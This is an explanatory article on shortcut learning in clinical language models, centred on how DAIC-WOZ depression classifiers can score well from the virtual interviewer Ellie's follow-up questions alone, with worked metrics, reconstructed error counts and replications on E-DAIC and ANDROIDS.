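# Shortcut learning from dataset artifacts in clinical speech and language models: DAIC-WOZ and other cases

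## What a shortcut is, and how depression detectors are trained and scored

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers on a dataset by using cues that have little to do with the task. It is a particular worry in medicine, where researchers have trained models to detect depression, dementia, Parkinson's disease and COVID-19 from recorded speech, and to draw clinical conclusions from written text. Many of these models score well on their developers' test data. The score sometimes reflects what patients say or how they say it, and sometimes reflects how the dataset was made, such as the questions an interviewer chose to ask, the room used for recording, how researchers recruited sick and healthy volunteers, or the habits of the people who labeled the data. The score alone doesn't show which, and a model that relies on features of the dataset may fail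 at another clinic, where the interviewers, rooms and patients are different.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and confounders

Most researchers use terms such as "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" informally, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that proposes a taxonomy of the field. The **intended evidence** is the part or property of the input that a task claims to assess. For a depression detector whose makers say it listens to patients, this is the participant's own language or voice. A **dataset artifact** is a regularity that comes from how people collected, recorded, annotated or merged the dataset, and not from the condition under study. A **shortcut** is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but is not the intended evidence and may stop predicting the label elsewhere. A **confounder** is a variable, such as gender, hospital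 or recruitment route, that is associated with both the input and the label.

An artifact becomes a shortcut only if it occurs more often with one label than with the other. A background hum that is the same in every recording, for example, cannot help a model guess who is ill.

In symbols, write the input as X = (E, R), where E is the intended evidence and R is the remainder, that is, everything else in the recording or transcript. Let Y be the label, 1 for depressed and 0 for not depressed. R offers a shortcut when, in the dataset,

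P(Y = 1 | R) ≠ P(Y = 1),

so that R alone helps to guess the label, while P(Y = 1 | R) takes a different value in the place where people will use the model.

In an invented example, a team records 100 people, half of them depressed. For practical reasons, 45 of the 50 depressed people sit in a room with a humming fan, and only 5 of the others do. The rule "hum means depressed" is right for 90 of the 100 people, and P(Y = 1 | hum) is 0.9. A clinic then installs a model that relies on this rule. Every room there hums and 30% of patients are depressed, so P(Y = 1 | hum) drops to 0.3. The rule flags everybody and is right for only 30 people in 100, although depressed speech has not changed. Testing the model on held-out recordings from the original 100 would not have exposed the problem, because the hum would be linked to depression in those recordings too.

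The division between E and R depends on what the makers claim the model does. A hospital might reasonably want software that reads a whole consultation, and the doctor's questions would then be fair evidence, but they are a shortcut if the makers present the model as a detector of depressed language. R may also depend on E, since interviewers base follow-up questions on what they have just heard. A shortcut can therefore be a strong and real correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the similar point that a correlation's strength does not determine whether it is spurious.

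This kind of success is commonly called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small involuntary movements by its questioners.

### DAIC-WOZ and its virtual interviewer

Much of the research on detecting depression from interviews uses one collection, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). It is part of a larger corpus presented in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014). The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California made the recordings while developing a computer agent to interview people and identify verbal and nonverbal signs of distress. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues,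 2014) describes the agent's purpose as decision support. It would give clinicians objective measurements to use alongside the self-assessment questionnaires they already had. The participants were veterans of the US armed forces and members of the public from Greater Los Angeles.

The agent is an animated character called Ellie, who talks to the participant from a screen. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, human operators in another room controlled her. A set-up like this, in which a hidden person operates what looks like an autonomous machine, is usually called "Wizard of Oz". DeVault and colleagues needed two operators, one for Ellie's speech and one for her nods and other gestures, because a single person could not coordinate both.

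The operator in charge of speech could not type freely. The team had fixed 191 utterances in advance:

| Type of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interview questions | 87 | "what are you like when you don't get enough sleep?" |
| Continuation prompts | 26 | "could you tell me more about that?" |
| Neutral backchannels | 24 | "uh huh" |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | "thank you" |
| Negative empathy | 14 | "i'm sorry" |
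| Positive empathy | 11 | "that's great" |
| Surprise responses | 5 | "wow!" |

DeVault and colleagues saw Ellie's fixed wording as an advantage over a human interviewer, because every participant who was asked a question heard it in the same words. But the operators still decided which questions to ask, and when. When the team later tried to automate Ellie, it found that the operators had seemed to follow the implications of each answer closely to judge when asking for more would draw out further disclosure. Ellie's side of the conversation therefore differs from one interview to the next, partly because of what the participant has said. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) found in *DAIC-WOZ* that a model can distinguish depressed from non-depressed participants using her side alone.

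The released corpus has 189 interviews. They last 7 to 33 minutes and average 16, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Database* page. Each comes with an audio file, a time-stamped transcript, and measurements from the video such as facial landmarks, gaze direction and head position. The institute withholds the video itself to protect privacy. Participants wore a head-mounted microphone, which sometimes picked up a little of Ellie's voice.

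The corpus manual, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, also describes a formatting difference between transcripts. For participants numbered above 363, software generated Ellie's side of the transcript, and each of her lines carries an identifier, so "yeah" appears as "yeah3 (yeah)". A model that reads the raw files could use this artifact to tell the earlier interviews from the later ones. The artifact would be a shortcut for detecting depression only if the share of depressed participants differed between the two groups.

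### The PHQ-8 and the labels

The label comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in before talking to Ellie, not from the interview or a clinician. The questionnaire, the PHQ-8, is the eight-question version of the Patient Health Questionnaire and covers symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep over the preceding two weeks. The possible answers are "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" and "nearly every day" (reproduced in *Predicting Individual Depression Symptoms from Acoustic Features During Speech*, 2024). They score 0 to 3 points, so totals run from 0 to 24. In DAIC-WOZ, a total of 10 or more gives the label "depressed". The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question of the longer PHQ-9, which is about suicidal thoughts, for ethical reasons, as Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues explain in *AVEC 2016* (2016). Their paper describes the research contest that turned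 the corpus into a benchmark.

A model that scores well on DAIC-WOZ has thus learned to predict which side of a cut-off a person's own questionnaire score falls on, which is screening, not diagnosis. This is a slightly odd target, because Ellie's designers wanted to supply something that questionnaires lack. The participants below the cut-off are also not a healthy control group, although papers often call them "controls". *Analyzing the Effect of Data Impurity on the Detection Performances* (2023) counts 14 of them in the corpus's category for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with 9 in the training data, 1 in the development data and 4 in the test data. Depression and PTSD overlap heavily in these interviews. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, reports a correlation of 0.84 between participants' PHQ-8 scores and their scores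 on a PTSD checklist.

The corpus comes in three fixed parts, with no participant in more than one. Counting everyone with a score of 10 or more as depressed gives these totals:

| Part | Interviews | Not depressed | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training split | 107 | 76 | 31 |
| Development split | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Test split | 47 | 33 | 14 |
| All | 189 | 132 | 57 |

The published figures for the training split disagree by one person. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, count 76 participants as not depressed and 31 as depressed, as in the table, while Burdisso and colleagues count 77 and 30. The difference probably comes from participant 409, who scored exactly 10 but is labelled "not depressed" in the released file, an error noted in *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification*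 (2024). Teams that correct the label count 31 depressed participants instead of 30. The figure of 14 for the test split comes from subtracting the counts for the other splits from Lin's total of 57, and *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) gives the same number. Bailey and Plumbley describe the 57 as people diagnosed with PTSD or depression, but 57 is the number of participants the questionnaire cut-off classes as depressed.

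One mislabelled participant hardly matters by itself, but other discrepancies are larger. The recall figures that Valstar and colleagues published for the 2016 contest are possible only if the development split then had 7 depressed participants and the test split had 9. Those splits now have 12 and 14, so scores from that contest are not comparable with later ones. *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (2024) lists 20 participants in E-DAIC, an extended version of the corpus, who are labelled "not depressed" despite scores of 10 or more. Fifteen of them have session numbers from the original DAIC-WOZ range, but Lin found only one mismatch in the original release. The number of wrong labels evidently depends on which release a team downloaded.

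The cut-off also varies. Mancini, Tanevska and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health*, point to a study that counted only scores above 10 as depressed, which makes its results hard to compare with those of other studies. They also criticize the corpus for having no channel for users to report errors or receive corrections. Known faults include three transcripts that lack Ellie's lines and four that are out of sync with the audio. Each team decides whether and how to fix them.

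### How a text classifier learns

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible label. In the simplest kind, every word has a weight, and the program adds up the weights of the words in the text. A large positive total means "depressed", and a large negative total means "not depressed". The weights are arbitrary at first. During training, the program goes through the 107 training interviews repeatedly, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Current systems use neural networks with millions of weights, which can take account of word order and context, but they are trained in the same basic way.

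Training adjusts a model's weights in whatever way lowers its error. No one labels which words are symptoms and which are interview routine. If one of Ellie's phrases separates depressed from non-depressed participants better than anything they say, the model will come to rely on that phrase.

Burdisso and colleagues used two classifiers. The first is a Longformer, a language model already trained on a large body of English text, to which the team added a final layer that outputs the label. They chose it because it accepts long inputs. Standard models of this family accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the participant's side of a training interview averages about 1,600. The second is a graph convolutional network, which represents interviews and words as points in one network and ignores word order. It assigns every word its own probability of belonging to the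 depressed group, so researchers can see afterwards which words influenced the decision.

The other two splits are for checking the result. Researchers try several versions of a model on the development split and keep the best. The test split is for a single final measurement, but many papers report results only on the development split, partly because the contest file for the test split gives participants' numbers and gender but no depression labels. Some copies of the corpus include a second file with the labels, according to *daic_woz_process*, adbailey1's code repository for cleaning the data.

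### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a classifier gives the following answers on the 35 development interviews:

| | Classified as depressed | Classified as not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed (12) | 8 | 4 |
| Not depressed (23) | 5 | 18 |

*Precision* for the depressed class is the share of its "depressed" answers that are right: 8 of 13, or 0.62. *Recall* is the share of depressed people it finds: 8 of 12, or 0.67. The *F1 score* combines them as

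F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.64 here. This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by calling everyone depressed and finding every case that way. The same sums for the "not depressed" class give a precision of 18/22, a recall of 18/23 and an F1 of 0.80.

*Macro F1* is the plain average of the two class scores, (0.64 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.72. *Weighted F1* weights each class by its size, (12 × 0.64 + 23 × 0.80) / 35, or about 0.75. The weighted figure is higher because the model does better on the larger class. Valstar and colleagues made macro F1 the contest's measure, and most later work on the corpus has also used it.

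The table is partly based on published results. Burdisso and colleagues report scores of 0.64, 0.80 and 0.72 for a Longformer that was given only the participants' words. With 12 depressed and 23 non-depressed people, only the counts in the table produce those scores.

Any such score needs comparing with what a model could get without listening. A program that always answers "not depressed" correctly classifies 23 of the 35 people, an accuracy of 66%. For the "not depressed" class, its precision is 23/35 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.79. For the "depressed" class, F1 is 0 because the program never identifies a depressed person. Its macro F1 is therefore about 0.40, and its weighted F1 about 0.52. Macro F1 rightly penalizes the constant answer more than accuracy does, but 0.40 is a low baseline, since tossing a coin for each participant would give a macro F1 of roughly 0.49.

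The small number of participants is another problem. If the classifier in the table had recognised one more of the 12 depressed participants, its macro F1 would have risen from 0.72 to about 0.76. Papers have reported improvements no bigger than that. Picking the best of many versions on the same 35 people inflates the score further, because some versions will suit those people by luck. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, reviewed 66 studies that used DAIC-WOZ for a related task, predicting the PHQ-8 score itself. Only 20 reported a result on a held-out test set, and 54 relied on a single training run, although training the same program again can give different results.

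## DAIC-WOZ: detecting depression from the interviewer's questions alone

Burdisso and colleagues began with a pattern in other teams' results. They collected the macro F1 scores that earlier papers had reported on the DAIC-WOZ development split and sorted them by what each model had as input:

| Input | Macro F1 of published models |
|---|---|
| Participant's words | 0.60, 0.64, 0.69, 0.84 |
| Participant's and Ellie's words | 0.77, 0.80, 0.83, 0.84, 0.86 |
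| Both speakers' words plus audio or video | 0.85, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96 |

Models with access to Ellie's side of the conversation mostly scored higher. Several of the teams that built them had argued that her questions give context that helps a model pick out the important parts of the answers. Burdisso and colleagues suspected a simpler explanation, that Ellie's prompts predict the label by themselves.

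The published scores are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because the models differ in design as well as in input. The best participant-only score, 0.84, comes from a graph network that the same group had built a year earlier, and it equals or beats the scores of four of the five text models that also used Ellie's words. The 0.84 in the second row dates from the 2016 contest, whose scores are not comparable with later ones.

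Williamson, Schwarzentruber and colleagues (2016), who reported that 2016 score in *Detecting Depression using Vocal, Facial and Semantic Communication Cues*, had already found that Ellie's words were a stronger indicator of depression than the participants' own. They considered this an advantage because they reasoned that people differ in how they talk for many reasons unrelated to depression, and that Ellie's wording is free of that variation. They also criticized earlier research for analyzing only one side of a text exchange. Some of their features came from specific points in the interview, such as mentions of a previous diagnosis or ongoing therapy. Their full system, which also used voice and facial movements, scored 0.81 on the development split but only 0.70 on the test split, about the same as the contest's baseline.

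### The two models

To separate the two explanations, Burdisso and colleagues trained the same model twice, once on the participants' words alone (the **participant-only model**) and once on Ellie's words alone (the **interviewer-only model**). Because the interviewer-only model never receives the participants' answers, it cannot do well by using the questions to interpret them.

They ran this comparison with two very different model designs to check whether the result depended on the design. One was the Longformer, a transformer neural network. A transformer repeatedly adjusts its representation of each token based on other tokens. Standard transformers compare every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. The Longformer compares most tokens only with their neighbors and lets a few positions connect to the whole text, so the computation grows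 in proportion to the length. One of these positions serves as a summary of the interview, which a final layer converts into a label.

The other design was the group's own graph network, which Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2023), in *Node-weighted Graph Convolutional Network for Depression Detection in Transcribed Clinical Interviews*, had first tried on participants' answers. The graph has a node for every training interview and a node for every word. A table of numbers, A, records how strongly each pair of nodes is connected:

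- Two different words have a connection if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Its strength is their pointwise mutual information, a measure of that excess.
- An interview and a word have a connection whose strength is the word's TF-IDF score. This is high for a word that is frequent in that interview and rare in the others.
- Each word has a connection to itself. Its strength is the word's PageRank, a measure of how central the word is in the graph.
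- All other entries are 0.

The network first rescales the table so that nodes with many strong connections don't swamp the rest. The rescaled table is Ã = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where D holds the total connection strength of each node. Two update steps follow:

H⁽¹⁾ = σ(Ã H⁽⁰⁾ W⁽⁰⁾)

Z = softmax(Ã H⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾)

H⁽⁰⁾ contains a starting description of every node. For a word, this is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking that word, and for an interview it is the list of its words' TF-IDF scores. Multiplying by Ã replaces each node's description with a weighted sum of its neighbors' descriptions. The weights in W⁽⁰⁾, which the network learns in training, reduce each description to 64 numbers, and σ sets any negative ones to zero. The second step combines the neighbors' descriptions again, and W⁽¹⁾ reduces each node's description to two numbers. The softmax function converts these into probabilities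 for "depressed" and "not depressed" that add up to 1.

Only interviews have labels, so training compares only the interviews' rows of Z with the labels. But the same equations and weights also produce probabilities for the words. A word strongly connected to the interviews of depressed participants usually gets a high probability of "depressed". Burdisso and colleagues call a word a keyword if this probability is above 0.5.

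Ignoring word order matters much less for Ellie's side of the interview than for the participant's. Her sentences come from a fixed stock, so a single word such as "therapy" can identify the question she asked.

The network's score also depends on how many words it may use. Burdisso and colleagues' 2023 paper reports that, on participants' answers, the network reached a macro F1 of 0.76 with the full vocabulary of 5,858 words, 0.79 with 1,952 words and 0.84 with the 250 words most useful for telling the groups apart. They chose the 250-word limit using the same 35 development interviews on which they measured the score. In E-DAIC, the extended version of the corpus, reducing the vocabulary to 250 words lowered the development score from 0.80 to 0.64 and raised the test score from 0.72 to 0.84. Changes this large suggest that the best vocabulary for one small group of people depends partly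 on chance.

### The interviewer-only scores

The Longformer's macro F1 was 0.72 with participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. The graph network's was 0.85 with participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. Burdisso and colleagues then combined the two versions of each model, classifying a person as depressed only if both versions did. The combined graph network scored 0.90, which they describe as the highest text-only score reported on the dataset. They presented this result to show how much deliberately exploiting Ellie's prompts could raise scores, not to propose a better detector. The combined Longformer scored 0.79, below the 0.84 it reached with Ellie's words alone.

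The interviewer-only models achieved this with very little text. Ellie speaks about 190 words in an average training interview, and the participant speaks about 620. Across all 107 training interviews, she uses 232 different words, while the participants use 5,858.

### How a question records an answer

Interview 381, from the development split, shows how Ellie's questions can indicate that a participant is depressed. Ellie asks, "have you been diagnosed with depression". She then asks how long ago that was, and the participant recalls being about ten years old, missing a lot of school, and seeing a therapist, a psychologist and a psychiatrist. When Ellie asks if they still go to therapy, the participant says they haven't gone since their teens. She asks why they stopped, and they say it wasn't helping.

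Even if we delete everything the participant said, Ellie's questions still show that the answer to the first one was yes, because Ellie then asks how long ago the participant was diagnosed. The operator chose that prompt after hearing the answer, so Ellie's half of the transcript contains evidence of the answer.

Burdisso and colleagues report that the graph network classified this participant using only four of Ellie's questions, all from this part of the conversation. The question about a diagnosis of depression was not among them. This makes sense because Ellie can also ask that question of people who answer no, while she asks the follow-ups only after a yes.

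Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose that Ellie asks 100 people whether they have had a diagnosis of depression, and that 34 of the 100 are depressed according to the questionnaire. Forty people say yes, of whom 28 are depressed, and 60 say no, of whom 6 are depressed. Ellie asks "how long ago were you diagnosed" after every yes and never after a no. Then

P(depressed | Ellie asks about a diagnosis) = 34/100 = 0.34

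P(depressed | Ellie asks how long ago) = 28/40 = 0.70.

The opening question doesn't change the probability of depression, but the follow-up doubles it to 0.70. This is also the probability of depression given a yes, because under this protocol the interviewer asks the follow-up if and only if the participant answers yes.

The cue is also an imperfect sign of current depression, because a diagnosis can be decades old, while the PHQ-8 covers only the preceding two weeks. Someone who has recovered from depression would get the same follow-ups as someone who is ill now, and a depressed person who has never seen a doctor about it would get none. A model that relies on the follow-ups is therefore detecting a history of diagnosis and treatment, which coincides with current symptoms often enough in this corpus for the model to score well.

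It may seem odd that Ellie's words could be a better guide to participants' depression than their own words are. Suppose that the operators did not know the questionnaire scores and reacted only to what they saw and heard. Any link between the label Y and Ellie's prompts Q then runs through the participant's behavior B, in a chain Y → B → Q. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory,

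I(Y; Q) ≤ I(Y; B),

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. So the prompts cannot contain more information about depression than the participant's behavior does. What they can do is present it more simply. A participant might reveal a past diagnosis in any of a thousand ways, and a model with 107 examples has little chance to learn them all, but Ellie reacts to each with one of the same few sentences. (The behavior in this argument includes tone of voice and facial expression. A transcript of the participant's words leaves those out, so Ellie's prompts might contain some information that the transcript doesn't.)

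### Where in the interview the evidence lies

Burdisso and colleagues checked the explanation by plotting where keywords occur. In their heatmaps, each column shows one interview from start to end, with stronger color where keywords are denser. The participant-only network's keywords are scattered over the whole interview with no consistent pattern, while the interviewer-only network's keywords form narrow bands. Nearly all interviews with depressed participants have such a band, usually a single one past the halfway point, and most of the bands fall where Ellie asks about past experiences with mental health problems. The bands are much less common in interviews with other participants. The heatmaps locate words that the network associates with depression, but they don't show that those words caused its decisions.

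A second check involved retraining. The team cut every interview in half and fitted the Longformer to one half at a time:

| Input | First half | Second half | Whole interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellie's words | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Participant's words | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The interviewer-only model falls to 0.60 without the second half of the interview, not far above the about 0.49 expected from a coin toss, but loses nothing without the first half. This fits the heatmaps well, even though they came from a different type of model. The participant's words show a similar but much smaller difference between halves. Still, half an interview contains many questions besides the follow-ups about diagnosis and therapy. Deleting only those follow-ups and retraining would have tested the mechanism more directly, but Burdisso and colleagues do not report doing this.

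The half-interview scores also make it unlikely that a limit on input length explains the whole gap between the participant-only score of 0.72 and the interviewer-only score of 0.84. The appendix links to a version of the Longformer that accepts at most 1,024 tokens. In the training interviews, Ellie's side averages 567 tokens, but the participant's side averages 1,606. Unless the team fed in the longer texts piece by piece, which they don't mention, the participant-only model would have missed more than a third of an average interview, making the comparison unfair. However, half of a participant's side averages only 800 to 900 tokens, and the model still scored no higher than 0.73 on those shorter texts. A model that could process both halves together might have done somewhat better.

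### From scores to errors

With only 35 people in the development split, it helps to know how many each model got wrong. Burdisso and colleagues don't give these counts, but their F1 scores for the two classes are enough to recover them, as in the earlier example of the participant-only Longformer. Every misclassified person counts as a miss for one class and a false alarm for the other, so both F1 scores depend on the same total number of errors, e:

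F1 = 2c / (2c + e),

where c is the number of people in that class whom the model classified correctly. For the interviewer-only graph network, the published scores are 0.85 for the depressed class and 0.91 for the other. Finding 11 of the 12 depressed people and correctly clearing 20 of the 23 others makes four errors, and gives 22/26 = 0.85 and 40/44 = 0.91. No other whole numbers fit both scores. The table below applies the same reconstruction to all six results. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the error rate, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

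| Model | Input | Macro F1 | Depressed people missed | False alarms | Errors out of 35 | Interval for error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.72 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14–42% |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6–29% |
| Longformer | Both must agree | 0.79 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8–33% |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6–29% |
| Graph network | Ellie | 0.88 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5–26% |
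| Graph network | Both must agree | 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3–22% |

Each increase in the graph network's score, from 0.85 to 0.88 and then to 0.90, amounts to a difference of one person. The network reached the record score of 0.90 by raising two fewer false alarms, but it missed one more depressed person, which would be a doubtful trade-off in screening.

The Longformer's improvement, from nine errors to five, is larger, but the intervals overlap a lot. Both versions classified the same 35 people, so it is more informative to compare them only on the people they classified differently. The agreement rule's results make it possible to work out how many there were, because the rule misses a depressed person if either version does and raises a false alarm only if both do. The participant-only Longformer alone was wrong about seven people, the interviewer-only Longformer alone was wrong about three,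 and both were wrong about two. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time (exact McNemar's test). For the graph network the split is four to three, which is no evidence of a difference.

An automatic search tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and kept the one with the best macro F1 on the development split, the same 35 interviews used in these calculations. The calculations don't account for that selection. If 100 unrelated models each misclassified 20% of people in the long run, they would average seven errors on 35 people, but there is an 85% chance that at least one would make two or fewer. One hundred settings of a single program produce much more similar results than that, so the true inflation is smaller, but all six scores are probably too high. The selection can also inflate one version's score more than the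 other's. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Longformers fitted again to the same split of 0.71 with participants' words and 0.73 with Ellie's, which works out to nine errors and eight.

A model given only Ellie's prompts can reach the range of scores that other teams had published as progress in detecting depression. A sample of 35 people gives little support to the stronger claim that her prompts are better evidence than the participants' answers, and another sample could easily reverse the ranking.

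The experiment also covers only text. Burdisso and colleagues note that Ellie can be heard in the recordings and that they had not tested the audio for the same problem. Developers of audio models may have included her speech unintentionally. Williamson and colleagues used the time stamps in the transcripts to extract the participants' speech, but found substantial errors in the stamps for some people, which left pieces of Ellie's speech in the extracted audio. In a few recordings she was also louder than the participant. They also noticed that her behavior seemed to change after roughly the first third of the participants, both in what she said and in how long her turns lasted. A model could pick up that change too, but it need not be linked to depression, just as the change in transcript format need not be.

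### Are the questions legitimate context?

One good reason to give a model both sides of the interview is that many answers can't be understood without the question. "Since I was a teenager" could be about therapy, smoking or playing the guitar. Researchers have therefore designed models that connect questions to answers. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) describes one that keeps the interviewer's questions and the participant's answers in separate parts of a graph, with links between them, and reports strong results on DAIC-WOZ-style data.

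A more ambitious argument is that a clinician's behavior carries information about the patient. An experienced interviewer may react to signs that nobody has thought to measure, and a transcript of the patient's words will not contain a hesitation or a look that made the interviewer change course. In *The Psychologist as an Interlocutor in Autism Spectrum Disorder Assessment*, Bone, Lee and colleagues (2014) studied autism severity and prosody, the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech. They hypothesized that the two speakers in an assessment influence each other, so they studied the psychologist's speech as well as the child's. *A computational approach to measure the linguistic characteristics of psychotherapy* likewise tests whether therapists' language is associated with their patients' diagnoses and symptom severity.

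*Dyadic Behavior Analysis in Depression Severity Assessment Interviews* (Scherer, Hammal and colleagues, 2014) reports a result of this type for depression. The study included 57 adults with major depression, each interviewed up to four times over 21 weeks, and 36 of them had enough usable data. The acoustic properties of the interviewers' voices varied strongly with the severity of the patients' depression, but those of the patients' own voices did not. The two speakers also adapted to each other less when the depression was more severe.

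This is evidence that an interviewer's behavior can carry information about a patient, but the severity scores were not fully independent of the interviewer. They came from the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, which the clinician fills in based on the interview. An interviewer who thinks a patient is very ill may speak more gently and also give a higher score, and her voice would then predict her own judgment. DAIC-WOZ does not have this particular problem, since the participants had completed the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie.

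The main objection to counting the questions as evidence is that a model that flags a participant because of them is repeating what Ellie's operator already knows. By the time Ellie asks how long ago someone was diagnosed, for example, the operator knows that there was a diagnosis.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) made the same argument about hospital medicine in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They trained models on nearly 43 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using only patients' demographic details, some information about the hospital and admission, and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day. The list records that a doctor ordered a blood test, for example, but not the result. The AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that had full medical records, including notes, vital signs and test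 results. For readmission within 30 days it was 0.71 against 0.77, and for long stays 0.82 against 0.86. The comparison is rough because the published model came from only two hospitals, but most of the predictive power seems to come from doctors' actions alone.

They describe such models as looking over the clinician's shoulder, and give an example of how this can go wrong. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The test comes back normal and the doctor stops worrying, but the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered. Ellie's follow-up questions are like the test order. A person asked "how long ago were you diagnosed" might answer that they recovered fully twenty years ago, but an interviewer-only model would still treat the question as evidence of depression.

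Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues see some value in such predictions. A hospital could use them to notice when a doctor's actions don't match what a scan shows. But their quality depends on work a clinician has already done, and a depression detector depends on the interviewer in the same way. If a clinic's interviewers asked everyone the same questions in the same order, the follow-ups would no longer distinguish depressed patients from others. Questions about therapy would also mean something different if interviewers asked them only when a patient brought it up. This dependence is most serious when a detector is meant to replace the interviewer.

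If questions are valuable because they help to interpret answers, a model that uses both should outperform one that uses questions alone. But the five text models in Burdisso and colleagues' survey that use both speakers' words score between 0.77 and 0.86, below the interviewer-only graph network's 0.88. Some models that add audio or video score higher, but the extra input could be the reason. Watawana and colleagues therefore suspect that the gains other teams attributed to context may come from the prompts themselves. The five models have different designs, so this is not a controlled comparison. The rule requiring both versions to agree doesn't provide one either, because it combines two separate predictions without using the questions to interpret the answers. A controlled comparison would require training the same design on the questions, on the answers, and on both together.

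## E-DAIC, ANDROIDS and the DAIC-WOZ test split: does the interviewer effect hold?

In 2026, Watawana and colleagues, including five of the six people behind the 2024 experiment, repeated it on two more corpora, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. They also scored the DAIC-WOZ models on the test split, which the earlier experiment had left out. They again used a Longformer and a graph network, each with a participant-only and an interviewer-only version. They trained no version on both speakers' words together, so the value of the questions as context is still untested.

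### Two more corpora

E-DAIC has 275 interviews in the same format as DAIC-WOZ, with Ellie on the screen and labels taken from the PHQ-8. According to the corpus manual, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *E-DAIC Depression Database*, human operators controlled Ellie in the sessions numbered 300 to 492, and software controlled her in those numbered 600 to 718. The manual contradicts two papers that describe the interviewer as fully automatic, one by Watawana and colleagues and the other *Dep-LLM* (2026), which presents a depression detector based on language models.

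The manual doesn't give a count for either kind, but the numbers 300 to 492 are those of the original DAIC-WOZ, which has 189 interviews. That leaves 86 run by software, with 56 in the test split, which contains only software-run sessions, and 30 in the training and development splits. More than two thirds of E-DAIC therefore consists of DAIC-WOZ interviews, split differently, and only the test split is entirely new.

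Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), who organized the research contest that introduced this split, wanted to see how well models did on conversations without a human operator. In *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, they warned that an operator might steer the conversation towards situations in which signs of depression are easier to observe.

A mixture of two kinds of session could create a shortcut of its own if depression were more common in one kind. It hardly is. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, count 86 depressed participants in E-DAIC. Subtracting the 57 from DAIC-WOZ leaves 29 among the software-run sessions, or 34%, against 30% in the others. (Here too the labels depend on the release. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) counts only 66 depressed participants. The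 difference equals the number of known labelling errors, several of which Watawana and colleagues corrected.)

ANDROIDS is a more independent check. *The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, 2023) describes recordings of 118 native Italian speakers, 116 of whom gave an interview. Psychiatrists had diagnosed 64 of the 116 with depression, defined broadly enough to include 15 people with bipolar disorder. The 52 controls, recruited by word of mouth, had never had mental health problems and were matched to the patients on age, gender and education. The interviewer asked a few questions about everyday life, such as what the person had done last weekend, and had instructions to speak as little as possible. An interviewer-only model ought therefore to have very little to learn from.

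### The development scores

| Corpus | Model | Macro F1, participant's words | Macro F1, interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC scores are for the development splits. ANDROIDS has no fixed development split, so its scores are averages over five rounds, with a different fifth of the speakers held out each time.

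The difference is largest on ANDROIDS, the corpus where the interviewer says least. There, a score of 0.79 corresponds to about 24 mistakes among 116 people, and a score of 0.98 to two or three. For the graph network, the counts are about seven and three. The versions score similarly on the two English corpora, with the participant-only Longformer slightly ahead on E-DAIC.

On DAIC-WOZ, the interviewer-only Longformer's score fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.73, a difference of three people, and the model lost most of its lead. Watawana and colleagues don't explain the drop. They tried two sizes of Longformer for each input and kept the better one, so it did not come from testing only a weaker variant. Ordinary variation between training runs may be enough to explain it.

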